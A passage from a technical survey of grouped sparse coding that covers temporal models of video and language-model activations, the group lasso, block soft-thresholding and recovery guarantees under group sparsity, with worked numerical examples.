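$$\dot\varphi_i(t) = \sum_k D_{ik}\,w_k(t) + \nu_i(t),$$

with few of the $w_k$ active at once and noise $\nu_i$. It ignores pairs with zero amplitude, whose phase has no meaning. A linear model is enough because steady motion, which makes the original coefficients oscillate, makes the phases rise in a straight line. A shift of one pixel advances a stripe pattern with a period of eight pixels by 45°, and one with a period of four pixels by 90°. A single component $w_k$ can therefore represent the shift if its weights are proportional to each atom's spatial frequency along the direction of motion.

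Some of the 100 components had these weights and produced the same movement in any pattern. Others moved only part of the patch, stretched it horizontally or warped it. Cadieu and Olshausen suspected that some components came from frames too far apart in time to show the motion correctly. They could not interpret others. When they later gave the second layer the amplitudes as well, it also learned larger structures such as long contours, textures and the boundaries between textures.

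### Slowness without sparseness

Lies and colleagues tested how much of the result in such models comes from slowness. They compared ISA with slow subspace analysis, which uses the same perpendicular filters and the same groups, here pairs, but minimises

$$\sum_t\sum_q \Big(\|W_qx_t\|^2 - \|W_qx_{t-1}\|^2\Big)^2.$$

On natural movies, ISA again found local filters, but slow subspace analysis found waves that covered the whole patch. On artificial patches that shifted so that whatever left one side re-entered at the other, slow subspace analysis recovered the sines and cosines of the Fourier transform. The combined energy of each sine–cosine pair does not change under such shifts.

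A filter that covers a small area responds only while an edge is inside that area, so it cannot be very slow. Sparseness, by contrast, favours small filters, because a filter that responds at fewer places is silent more often. Lies and colleagues then optimised weighted mixtures of the two objectives. One mixture achieved more than 80% of the possible gain on both measures, and its filters resembled those from ISA. The researchers concluded that sparseness had largely determined the filter shapes in earlier models that combined both principles. The local stripes of the amplitude–phase model are therefore weak evidence for slowness, although the smoothness term may still have helped to pair the atoms.

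### Inferring the size of each group

The amplitude–phase model fixes the group size at two. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009), in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, let the data determine it. Their model gives each feature $k$ an identity variable $s_k$, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and several attributes $z_{kj}$, which describe its current appearance. The image in frame $t$ is

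$$x_t = \sum_k s_k(t)\sum_j z_{kj}(t)\,w_{kj} + \text{noise},$$

where $w_{kj}$ are the atoms in group $k$. Whether a feature is present depends on whether it was present in the previous frame, and its attributes change smoothly. The separate identity variable addresses a weakness of the group norm, which confuses a faint instance of a feature with a poor match. In this model, a low-contrast stripe can have $s_k = 1$ and small attributes.

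To find the group sizes, Berkes and colleagues started with more atoms than they expected to need. They gave each atom a prior concentrated around zero, with an adjustable width, and estimated a probability distribution over the atoms instead of a single best setting. When a model has superfluous atoms, its probability is spread over many settings that fit the data no better, so the estimation favours shrinking those atoms to zero, which removes them from their groups. A plain maximum-likelihood fit would never remove them, since extra atoms can only improve the fit.

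They applied the method to video from a camera on the head of a cat exploring outdoors, using patches reduced to 81 dimensions. The model began with 30 groups of six atoms, or 180 in total, and 96 remained. Most groups ended with two to four dimensions. Atoms in the same group had similar positions, orientations and stripe widths but unrelated phases. When a grating drifted past, the probability that a feature was present rose quickly and then stayed constant, while its attributes oscillated. Every identity variable counted as a complex cell, and every remaining attribute as a simple cell, by the index that physiologists use to classify cells.

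Berkes and colleagues also shuffled the frames and fitted the model again. This time 122 atoms remained, some groups disappeared entirely, and most of the others kept all six dimensions. Atoms within a group still had similar orientations, but their stripe widths matched much less closely. Without the frames' order in time, the model could group atoms only by how often they were active in the same frame, as ISA does.

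The experiment is good evidence that time order affects the grouping, but it makes the inferred group sizes harder to interpret. Six was the largest size allowed, so the shuffled groups might have grown further with a higher limit. The sizes in the ordered video are better determined because most are below the limit, but they depend on the assumption that features persist and attributes change smoothly. Berkes and colleagues compared these sizes with recordings from the visual cortex. One study of the cortex found that most complex cells were sensitive to two dimensions, and another found two to eight. There is no such external measurement for neural network activations.

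### From frames to tokens

Successive video frames show almost the same scene, but successive tokens are usually different words, so a weekday feature may be active at the token "Monday" and inactive at the next one. The smoothness term in the amplitude–phase objective would penalize such a feature. Suppose the best amplitude without any penalties is 1, with $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. If the feature persists at a constant level, the best amplitude is 0.95. If it is active at only one token, the smoothness term penalizes both the rise and the fall, and the best amplitude drops to 0.32. A feature for the topic or language of a passage would not shrink in this way.

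Language-model activations depend on earlier tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, projected each activation onto the main directions of up to 100 preceding ones and recovered up to about 80% of its variance. This figure overstates how predictable an activation is, since the projection uses the activation itself to choose the best combination of those directions. They also found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text. The usual training objective for SAEs sums a separate penalty for each token. Read as a probabilistic model, it assumes that codes at different tokens are independent and equally sparse throughout the text.

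Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_p$ from the preceding activations, using the current activation to set each one's weight. An SAE encoder then computes the novel code $z_n$ from what remains, and only $z_n$ has to be sparse.

Lubana and colleagues trained the model on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. On web text, the trained model explained 79% of the variance, the same as the best standard SAE in their comparison. The novel code alone explained 66% and the predictable code alone 17%, although the predictable part accounted for about 80% of the reconstruction's length. The predictable code mostly reconstructs what neighbouring activations have in common, while the novel code contains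 most of what distinguishes one token from another.

They then split the activations of each sequence into slowly and quickly changing halves with equal energy, and measured each code's similarity to each half on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Some of this contrast follows from the design, because a weighted average over earlier tokens is bound to change slowly. A more informative test used 50 synthetic stories with known event boundaries. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when both came from the same event, while standard SAE codes had little similarity between tokens in general.

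Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a single-token encoder and changed the training loss. They reserved 20% of 16,000 atoms for high-level features, which must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. The other 80% fit what is left. A contrastive loss applies only to the high-level code $z$. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, its first half is

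$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^N\exp s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)})},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity. The second half exchanges the roles of the two tokens. Suppose the batch has two pairs, and codes have a similarity of 0.9 within a pair and 0.1 across pairs. This half of the loss is then 0.37. If the high-level code were the same for every token, all similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69. The comparison with other pairs thus prevents the constant solution, as the variance constraint does in slow feature analysis.

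Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B with an average of 20 active atoms per token. They then tested whether simple classifiers could use the codes of exam questions to identify each token's part of speech, the question it came from, and that question's subject. The temporal SAEs clearly outperformed two standard types on question and subject, with little or no loss on part of speech. Identifying the question is close to the training objective, which already separates tokens by sequence. The subject result is stronger evidence that the method finds meaning, since the training used no subject labels.

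These results support persistence as a cue for the broad content of a text. Cadieu and Olshausen's video model separated a slow amplitude from a fast phase within each feature, whereas the two language-model methods separate slow features or components from fast ones, and neither groups atoms into subspaces. A direct counterpart to the video model would encourage group norms to persist across nearby tokens and leave the coordinates inside each group free to change. That could suit a feature that several neighbouring tokens share, but it would not recover a weekday plane from isolated mentions of a day. Lists of days would activate the same plane repeatedly, but words for meetings or appointments often occur nearby too, so persistence alone could group directions by topic instead of by subspace.

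## The group lasso and block soft-thresholding, 1999–2006

Statisticians who used group norms in regression usually knew the groups in advance. They wanted to find out which groups mattered and how much weight to give each.

A regression predicts a response, such as a baby's birth weight, from a weighted sum of predictors, such as facts about the mother. If $y$ lists the responses and the columns of $X$ hold the predictors, the lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, finds the weights $\beta$ that minimise

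$$\tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|.$$

This is sparse coding with a fixed dictionary. The response is the activation, the predictors are the atoms and the weights are the code. If the columns of $X$ are perpendicular unit vectors, each weight is $u_i = X_i\cdot y$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$, or exactly zero if $|u_i|$ is at most $\lambda$. Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding.

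### A group that the lasso breaks up

Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, analysed the weights of 189 babies. One predictor was the number of previous premature labours, recorded as none, one, or two or more. Statisticians call such a variable a factor and its values levels. Once the model includes an overall average, a factor with three levels needs two columns, and there are many ways to choose them.

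Suppose that levels A, B and C are equally common, and that the average response at C is halfway between those at A and B. One coding has a column comparing A with B and another comparing C with the average of A and B. In suitable units, its products $u$ are 2 and 0. A second coding compares A with C, and B with the average of A and C. For the same data, its products are 1.00 and 1.73.

With $\lambda = 1.2$, the lasso weights are (0.8, 0) under the first coding and (0, 0.53) under the second. The second solution drops the column that compares A with C, so it gives these levels the same effect, although they differ in the data. With $\lambda = 1.8$, the lasso keeps the factor under the first coding and drops it under the second. Yuan and Lin objected to this dependence on the coding. They also noted that the lasso often selects more factors than necessary, because one strong column is enough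 to select a factor.

### The sum of group norms

Sergey Bakin had proposed a solution in his 1999 doctoral thesis. Bakin, in *Adaptive regression and model selection in data mining problems*, replaced the lasso's constraint with one that allows any grouping of the predictors and selects whole groups. Yuan and Lin developed the idea further under the name group lasso. If group $g$ has $p_g$ columns $X_g$ and weights $\beta_g$, their version minimises

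$$\tfrac12\Big\|y - \sum_g X_g\beta_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_g\sqrt{p_g}\,\|\beta_g\|.$$

In the example above, the group norm is 2 under both codings, so the decision to keep the factor no longer depends on the coding.

The factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ compensates for group size. For an irrelevant group, the products $X_g^\top y$ contain only noise. If each has standard deviation $\sigma$, their Euclidean norm is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{p_g}$, which is $\sigma$ for a single column and $4\sigma$ for a group of 16. Without the factor, large groups would often enter the model by chance.

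The sum of group norms, written $\|\beta\|_{2,1}$, is called a mixed norm because it takes the Euclidean norm within each group and adds the results. The number of groups with a nonzero norm is written $\|\beta\|_{2,0}$. For three groups with weights (3, 4), (0, 0) and (0, 1), the group norms are 5, 0 and 1, so the mixed norm is 6 and the count is 2. The sum of the absolute values of the weights is 8.

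The norms must not be squared, because the sum of squared group norms equals the sum of all squared weights, whatever the grouping. The square root that Adelson and Bergen suggested for practical reasons is therefore essential here.

### Why whole groups reach zero

Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, explain the zeros in the solution by the shape of the penalty's unit ball, the set of weights whose penalty is at most 1. Minimising the error within scaled versions of this ball gives the same solutions as adding the penalty with different strengths $\lambda$. When the columns are perpendicular unit vectors, the best weights are the point in the scaled ball closest to the unpenalised solution.

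Take three weights, with the first two in a group and the third on its own. The group lasso's ball is the set where

$$\sqrt{\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2}+|\beta_3| \le 1.$$

The group lasso's ball looks like two cones joined at their circular bases, with tips at $\beta_3 = \pm1$. The lasso's ball is an octahedron, and the Euclidean norm's is a sphere. The points on these balls closest to the unpenalised weights (3, 4, 2) are as follows.

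| Ball | Closest point to (3, 4, 2) |
|---|---|
| Sphere | (0.56, 0.74, 0.37) |
| Octahedron | (0, 1, 0) |
| Double cone | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The double cone has a sharp rim where the bases meet, so many starting points have their closest point on the rim, where $\beta_3 = 0$. The rim is a smooth circle with no corners, so it doesn't favor points where just one of the first two weights is zero. Both weights in this pair are zero at the tips. The closest point to (0.6, 0.8, 2.5), for example, is the tip (0, 0, 1), as it is for any starting point whose third weight exceeds the length of the pair by 1 or more.

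### Deriving the block soft-threshold

With perpendicular unit columns, the problem splits into one problem per group. Let $u$ be the group's unpenalised weights and $\theta$ the penalty strength, which is $\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$ in Yuan and Lin's version. The task is to find the $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|u - z\|^2 + \theta\|z\|.$$

If $z$ is not zero, the gradient exists and must vanish:

$$z - u + \theta\frac{z}{\|z\|} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \Big(1+\frac{\theta}{\|z\|}\Big)z.$$

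Therefore $z$ points in the same direction as $u$, and taking lengths gives $\|u\| = \|z\| + \theta$. This is possible only if $\|u\| > \theta$. If instead $\|u\|\le\theta$, compare any $z$ with zero. The difference in cost is

$$\tfrac12\|z\|^2 - u\cdot z + \theta\|z\| \;\ge\; \tfrac12\|z\|^2 + (\theta-\|u\|)\|z\| \;\ge\; 0,$$

because $u\cdot z$ is at most $\|u\|\|z\|$. Zero is then the best choice. The two cases combine into the block soft-threshold,

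$$z = \max\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\|u\|},\,0\Big)\,u.$$

Block soft-thresholding $u = (3,4)$ with $\theta = 2$ multiplies it by $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$, giving (1.8, 2.4). The length falls from 5 to 3 and the angle stays at 53°. Thresholding each coordinate separately gives (1, 2), which has a length of 2.24 and an angle of 63°.

Rotating the axes inside the group can give the same vector coordinates (5, 0). The block rule then gives (3, 0), which is (1.8, 2.4) in the original axes, as before. The coordinate rule also gives (3, 0), so its result in the original axes has changed from (1, 2) to (1.8, 2.4).

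If a circular feature has a radius of 2.5 and the threshold is 2, the block rule shrinks the circle to a radius of 0.5. The coordinate rule sets both coordinates to zero near the diagonals, which removes the feature at 18% of its angles.

### Solving for overlapping groups

When columns in different groups are not perpendicular, each group's solution depends on the others, so the problem must be solved iteratively. Yuan and Lin updated one group at a time while holding the others fixed, a method called block coordinate descent. The steps below use the dictionary notation, with $x$ for the activation, $V_g$ for the atoms of group $g$ and $z_g$ for their coefficients.

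```
set every z_g to 0 and r to x
repeat until the values settle:
    for each group g:
        u   = V_gᵀ r + z_g
        new = max(1 − λ√p_g / ‖u‖, 0) · u
        r   = r − V_g (new − z_g)
        z_g = new
```

The vector $r$ holds what the current code leaves unexplained. Adding $z_g$ back in the first step gives the best weights for this group with the other groups held fixed. *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (Huang, Breheny and Ma, 2012) points out that no step can increase the objective and that, because the problem is convex, the group lasso's iterations converge to a global minimum.

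Proximal gradient methods update all groups at once:

```
repeat until the values settle:
    r = x − Σ V_g z_g
    for each group g:
        u   = z_g + η V_gᵀ r
        z_g = max(1 − ηλ√p_g / ‖u‖, 0) · u
```

The more the groups overlap, the smaller the step size $\eta$ has to be. If two groups spanned the same plane, then with $\eta = 1$ each would fit the whole residual, and together they would overshoot by a factor of two. According to *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011), the thresholding step also has a closed form for many other penalties, so the same loop works for them.

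When this loop starts from zero, its first pass multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies the block soft-threshold. Fel and colleagues use this form for the encoder of one of their group-sparse dictionaries, but they learn the matrix separately.

Proximal gradient steps work for any columns if $\eta$ is small enough, but the update in block coordinate descent needs the columns within each group to be orthonormal (perpendicular unit vectors). Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, warn that orthonormalising them beforehand changes the problem, because it changes the norm of the weights. For example, if a group has two unit atoms at 60° to each other, the coefficients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same norm, 1.41, but produce vectors of length 1.73 and 1.00. Huang and colleagues recommend penalising the length of $X_g\beta_g$,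 the group's contribution to the prediction, which is equivalent to orthonormalising the columns first. This is also the better choice for a dictionary, because the contribution does not depend on which atoms span the subspace.

### Shrinkage and false groups

Yuan and Lin tested the method on simulated data with 15 three-level factors, only three of which affected the response. They ran 200 simulations with 50 observations each. They compared the method with least angle regression, a close relative of the lasso, and with stepwise selection, which removes factors one at a time.

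| Method | Average factors selected | Average model error |
|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | 8.8 | 1.31 |
| Least angle regression | 10.4 | 1.72 |
| Stepwise selection | 5.9 | 2.39 |

The group lasso had the lowest error of the three, but it kept at least 5.8 irrelevant factors on average. In another simulation, with continuous factors, its error did not differ significantly from that of least angle regression. On the birth-weight data, its prediction error was about 6% lower than that of stepwise selection, although the test set contained only 38 babies.

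The extra factors arise partly because the block soft-threshold shortens every active group by $\theta$. This leaves an unexplained part of length $\theta$ in each group, and other groups can respond to it. Suppose three perpendicular groups are active, each with a true length of 5, and $\theta = 2$. A fourth, inactive group contains a direction that has an overlap of 0.4 with the active direction in each of the three. Its response to the unexplained parts is $3 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 2.4$, which exceeds the threshold, so the fourth group enters the model. It still enters if the threshold is lowered to 0.2, because the response is then 0.24.

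Wei and Huang (2010), in *Consistent group selection in high-dimensional linear regression*, showed that the group lasso does not in general select the correct groups, even with a lot of data, and tends to include unimportant ones. Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, proved that a correct grouping can reduce the amount of data needed. But they also found a bias that grows with the total size of the active groups, which they considered inherent to the method. In the perpendicular case, this bias comes from the threshold $\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$, which adds $\lambda^2p_g$ to the squared error for each active group, even if only one of the group's weights should be nonzero.

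Wei and Huang's remedy is the adaptive group lasso, which runs the method twice and penalises groups less if they had large norms in the first run. Suppose two groups have unpenalised norms of 5 and 2.2. A threshold of 2 reduces them to 3 and 0.2. Dividing the threshold by these reduced norms gives new thresholds of 0.67 and 10. Applying these to the original norms leaves 4.33 and 0, so the strong group recovers most of its norm and the weak one is set to zero. Wei and Huang proved that this selects the correct groups under certain conditions.

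Another remedy is to stop shrinking groups that pass the threshold. Antoniadis and Fan had studied this block hard-threshold in 2001, along with the soft one, for wavelet denoising. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) lies between hard and soft thresholding. It shrinks short groups and leaves long ones unchanged, and a parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the shrinkage fades. The table shows the resulting lengths for a threshold of 2 and $\gamma = 2.7$.

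| Input length | Soft | MCP | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The penalties behind the last two columns are not convex, so an algorithm may stop at a local minimum. Hard thresholding is also discontinuous, since it sets an input just below 2 to zero but leaves one just above 2 unchanged.

One can also fix the number of groups instead of the threshold, keeping the $k$ groups with the largest norms and setting the others to zero. This removes the shrinkage and makes sparsity easy to control, but every input gets $k$ groups, however many features it contains. It can also select the wrong groups if the norms come from a single matrix multiplication. In the example with three active groups of length 5, the inactive fourth group has an initial response of $3\times0.4\times5 = 6$, so with $k=3$ it would displace one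 of the active groups.

### Zeros inside a group

The group lasso generally makes all weights in an active group nonzero. Friedman and colleagues added the lasso penalty to it, which gives the sparse group lasso:

$$\Big\|y-\sum_g X_g\beta_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_g\|\beta_g\| + \lambda_2\sum_i|\beta_i|.$$

When the columns are perpendicular and have unit length, the solution applies the coordinate threshold first and then the block threshold. With a coordinate threshold of 1 and a block threshold of 2, the input (4, 0.5) becomes (3, 0) and then (1, 0). The software package described in *sparsegl* (2022) uses one overall penalty strength and a parameter $\alpha$ that sets the balance between the two penalties.

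Huang and colleagues explain that in a genetic study, the groups are genes and the columns are individual markers, so it matters which markers within a gene are relevant. They report an analysis of 532 markers in 30 genes, from 400 people with an eye disease and 400 without. The group lasso selected 435 markers, with a cross-validation error of 39.0%. A method that can also set coefficients to zero within a selected group chose 11 markers, with an error of 39.1%.

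A multidimensional feature has no preferred axes. Rotating the input (4, 0.5) by 45° gives coordinates of about 3.18 and −2.47, and the sparse group lasso now keeps both. The added penalty therefore restores the dependence on axes that the group norm had removed. It is useful only if the individual atoms in a group have their own meaning.

### Groups that switch on and off

Fel and colleagues give a probabilistic reason to penalise the number of active groups. They assume that each group is off with probability $1-\pi$ and otherwise takes a random position, uniformly distributed in a ball of radius $R$. Groups switch on independently, and Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ blurs the activation. For a fixed dictionary $D$ containing the atoms of all groups, the most probable code minimises

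$$\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(B_R)$ is the volume of the ball. The count appears because an inactive group contributes $\log(1-\pi)$ to the log-probability of the code, and an active one contributes $\log\pi - \log\mathrm{vol}(B_R)$ wherever it lies in the ball. The difference is the same for every active group.

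For example, if a two-dimensional group is active on 1% of inputs, $R = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, then $\lambda$ is 2.24. When the groups are perpendicular, activating one reduces the squared-error term by $\tfrac12\|u\|^2$. The best code therefore applies the block hard-threshold, which keeps groups with $\|u\| > \sqrt{2\lambda} = 2.12$ without shrinking them. A group active on 0.1% of inputs would need a $\lambda$ of 2.82, so using one value for all groups assumes that they are equally common.

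The formula is less reliable for setting $\lambda$, because it compares the probability of an exact zero with a probability density, whose value depends on the units. If one measured the same activations in units a hundred times larger, $R$ would be 0.05 and the formula would give a negative $\lambda$, which would reward active groups. Fel and colleagues also note that $\lambda$ increases with the dimension of the group, but this too holds only if $R$ is large enough in the chosen units. The argument supports counting groups better than it supports any particular penalty strength.

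Minimising the count exactly is hard in general, because it means searching over sets of groups. With 1,000 groups, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten. The usual substitute is the sum of norms, which makes the problem convex. For a group whose norm is at most 1, the norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count. The sum of norms also follows from a density proportional to $\exp(-\alpha\|z_g\|)$, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose for ISA. However, it shrinks the groups, because its penalty grows with their length. It adds ten times as much for a group of length 5 as for one of length 0.5, while the count adds the same amount for both.

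## How much a correct grouping helps, 2008–2011

The group lasso keeps or rejects a whole group at once, so it makes fewer decisions than the lasso. Between 2008 and 2011, statisticians and signal-processing engineers worked out how much this helps when the groups are correct.

### Strong group sparsity

Huang and Zhang defined a weight vector $\beta$ as $(g,k)$ strongly group-sparse if all its nonzero weights lie in at most $g$ groups, and those groups contain at most $k$ weights in total. Because $k$ counts any zeros in those groups, it can be larger than $\|\beta\|_0$, the number of nonzero weights.

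Let $n$ be the number of observations, $p$ the number of weights and $m$ the number of groups. If no small set of columns is nearly redundant, the squared error of the estimated weights is at most of order

$$\frac{k + g\ln m}{n}\ \text{ for the group lasso,}\qquad \frac{\|\beta\|_0\,\ln p}{n}\ \text{ for the lasso.}$$

Both expressions omit constants. The term $k$ reflects the error from estimating $k$ numbers from noisy data, and the logarithms reflect the search for the weights that matter.

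The logarithm arises because some irrelevant columns fit the noise by chance. If each column's response to noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the largest of $p$ such responses is about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$. The lasso's threshold has to exceed this value, and it then shrinks every active weight by the same amount. For a group of $k_0$ columns, Huang and Zhang show that the norm of the noise stays below

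$$\sqrt{k_0} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\eta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. Covering all $m$ groups requires an $\eta$ of about $1/m$, which adds $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ to the threshold for the group's norm. The addition is the same whether the group has two columns or twenty, so the method pays for the search once per group. With 512 columns in groups of four, the group threshold is about 2 + 3.1 = 5.1. The lasso's threshold is 3.5 for each weight, which adds up to a length of 7.1 over four weights.

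They tested the theory with 512 weights in 128 groups of four. Sixteen groups were active, giving 64 nonzero weights, each +1 or −1. The group lasso's expression gives $64 + 16\ln 128 \approx 142$, and the lasso's gives $64\ln 512 \approx 399$. They used a random matrix, 192 observations and a little noise. In the run they display, the error was 4% of the length of the true weights for the group lasso and 34% for the lasso. The group lasso was also clearly better on average over 100 runs.

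The two expressions differ by a factor of 2.8 in squared error, or only 1.7 in error, but the measured errors in that run differ by a factor of eight. Huang and Zhang attribute the lasso's poor result to the small number of observations. The error rates apply only once there are enough observations, and the lasso needs more than the group lasso. For a random matrix, the required number grows as $k + g\ln(m/g)$ for the group lasso and as $\|\beta\|_0\ln(p/\|\beta\|_0)$ for the lasso, because each method must distinguish among all possible sets of active weights. There are about $10^{20}$ ways to choose 16 groups out of 128, but more than $10^{82}$ ways to choose 64 weights out of 512.

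They also kept the 64 nonzero weights and varied the number of groups that contained them. The lasso's error did not change, while the group lasso's grew with the number of groups. The expression for the group lasso also grows with the number of groups.

| Group size | Active groups | $k + g\ln m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 463 |
| 2 | 32 | 241 |
| 4 | 16 | 142 |
| 8 | 8 | 97 |
| 16 | 4 | 78 |

With groups of one, the two methods are identical, so 463 differs from the lasso's 399 only because of the missing constants. With large groups, the value approaches 64, because even a perfect choice of groups leaves 64 weights to estimate.

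According to these expressions, the group lasso's advantage in squared error is always smaller than the group size, so correctly grouping a two-dimensional feature such as the weekday circle reduces the error by less than a factor of two. The stronger reason to group such features is to represent the plane as a single unit, rather than to gain statistical efficiency. The reduction also depends on correct groups. In other simulations by Huang and Zhang, the lasso outperformed the group lasso when the groups were wrong.

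### Many regressions with the same relevant variables

A smaller upper bound on the error does not prove that a method is better, because the other method's bound may be loose. Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2010) made this point about earlier comparisons, including their own, in *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity*. They added lower bounds, which limit how small a method's error can be. In some important cases, the lasso's lower bound is greater than the group lasso's upper bound, so the group lasso does have the smaller error. They also proved that no method can improve on the group lasso's rate by more than a logarithmic factor across all group-sparse weights.

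Their main application has $T$ regressions that share the same relevant variables. For example, $T$ customers might each rate $n$ products that have $M$ recorded attributes, such as price and colour, when only $s$ of the attributes matter to anyone. The weights that all the customers give to one attribute form a group, so there are $M$ groups of size $T$. With high probability, the average squared prediction error is at most

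$$\frac{128\,\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{s}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{A\ln M}{T}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\kappa$ is small when some active attributes are nearly redundant. The guarantee holds with higher probability when $A$ is larger. This is the same rate as Huang and Zhang's, with $k = sT$ weights in $g = s$ groups and $nT$ observations.

The logarithm is divided by the group size. With 1,000 attributes and $A = 5$, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99.8%, and the factor in brackets is 35.5 for one customer, 18.3 for two, 4.5 for ten and 1.35 for a hundred. When the number of customers $T$ is much larger than $\ln M$, the number of irrelevant attributes hardly affects the bound. With a single customer, each group contains only one weight, so the logarithm is not reduced and the group lasso has no advantage.

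These bounds concern prediction, which is easier than finding the right groups. Lounici and colleagues also prove a weaker prediction bound that needs no condition on the columns. For a dictionary, this means a code can reconstruct an activation well even when the groups overlap so much that it uses the wrong ones. To identify the correct groups, Lounici and colleagues need a stricter limit on the overlap and must discard groups with small norms after fitting. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right subspaces.

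### Recovering a code from a known dictionary

Engineers in compressed sensing studied a closely related problem, how to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. They observed $x = Dz$, where $D$ is the measurement matrix and $z$ is the unknown signal. The same equation describes an activation $x$ with an overcomplete dictionary $D$ and a code $z$.

Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, assumed that each signal is a sum of parts from $k$ subspaces in a known list. The difference between two codes that each have $k$ active groups has at most $2k$ active groups, so the data determine every such code if and only if $Dz \neq 0$ for every nonzero $z$ with at most $2k$ active groups.

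In practice, $D$ also has to keep such codes well away from zero, or a little noise could make two of them indistinguishable. The block restricted isometry constant $\delta_k$ measures how well $D$ preserves their lengths. It is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_k)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta_k)\|z\|^2$$

holds for every code with at most $k$ active groups. A constant of 0 means that $D$ preserves these lengths exactly. The ordinary restricted isometry constant is at least as large, because it applies to the same number of nonzero coefficients in any positions.

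Eldar and Mishali illustrate the benefit of grouping with six unit-length atoms in four dimensions, divided into three groups of two. The restricted isometry constant is 0.866 for codes with two nonzero coefficients anywhere, and 0.289 if the two coefficients must share a group. With four nonzero coefficients anywhere, two different codes can produce the same data. With two active groups, the lower bound of the restricted isometry property still holds with a constant of 0.966. The upper bound needs a constant of about 1.09, but uniqueness depends only on the lower bound, so the data uniquely determine every code with one active group.

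Instead of searching for the code with the fewest active groups, Eldar and Mishali minimise the sum of group norms among the codes that reproduce the data. They prove that this returns the true code whenever $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$. If noise of length at most $\varepsilon$ corrupts the data, and the method allows a misfit of up to $\varepsilon$, then the error in the code is at most

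$$\frac{4\sqrt{1+\delta_{2k}}}{1-(1+\sqrt2)\,\delta_{2k}}\;\varepsilon.$$

This bound is $8.5\varepsilon$ for $\delta_{2k} = 0.2$ but $138\varepsilon$ for $\delta_{2k} = 0.4$, so the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful before it formally stops applying. If the code is only approximately group-sparse, the bound gains a term that depends on the norms of the groups outside the best $k$.

The method can work outside these limits. For the six atoms above, Eldar and Mishali tried the code (0, 0, 1, −1, −1, 0.1), which has two active groups. Minimising the sum of absolute values returned (−0.03, 0, 0.91, −1.03, −1.03, 0), which uses all three groups, while minimising the sum of group norms returned the true code. Eldar and Mishali incorrectly describe the true code as the only block-sparse code that fits the data. The code (−0.14, 2.21, 0, 0, −1.14, −2.37) also has two active groups and produces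 the same data, but its group norms add up to 4.85, against 2.42 for the true code. The method's success here depends on the particular code and is not guaranteed by the dictionary.

A correct grouping can also leave a worst-case guarantee unchanged. This happens when several signals have their nonzero entries in the same positions and the same matrix measures each signal separately. In the worst case, the signals are identical, so measuring more than one adds no information, and the group condition reduces to the ordinary condition for a single signal. Methods that process the signals together still do better in practice, because real signals are rarely identical.

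Recovery algorithms that do not minimise a norm can also use groups. Iterative hard thresholding alternates a gradient step on the squared error with a step that keeps only the largest coefficients. *Compressive Sensing of Analog Signals Using Discrete Prolate Spheroidal Sequences* (2011) describes a group version, in which the second step instead finds the closest vector with $K$ active groups by keeping the $K$ groups with the largest norms. The same substitution works for CoSaMP, another standard algorithm.

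*Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008), by Baraniuk and colleagues, developed recovery algorithms with guarantees for many kinds of structure. For $K$ active groups of $J$ coefficients, the group versions need a number of random measurements proportional to $JK$, with no logarithm. This agrees with Huang and Zhang's $k + g\ln(m/g)$ if the groups have at least about $\ln(m/g)$ coefficients each, because the first term then dominates. In simulations, the group version of CoSaMP needed fewer measurements than ordinary CoSaMP for the same performance, and it converged faster.

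### Overlap between subspaces

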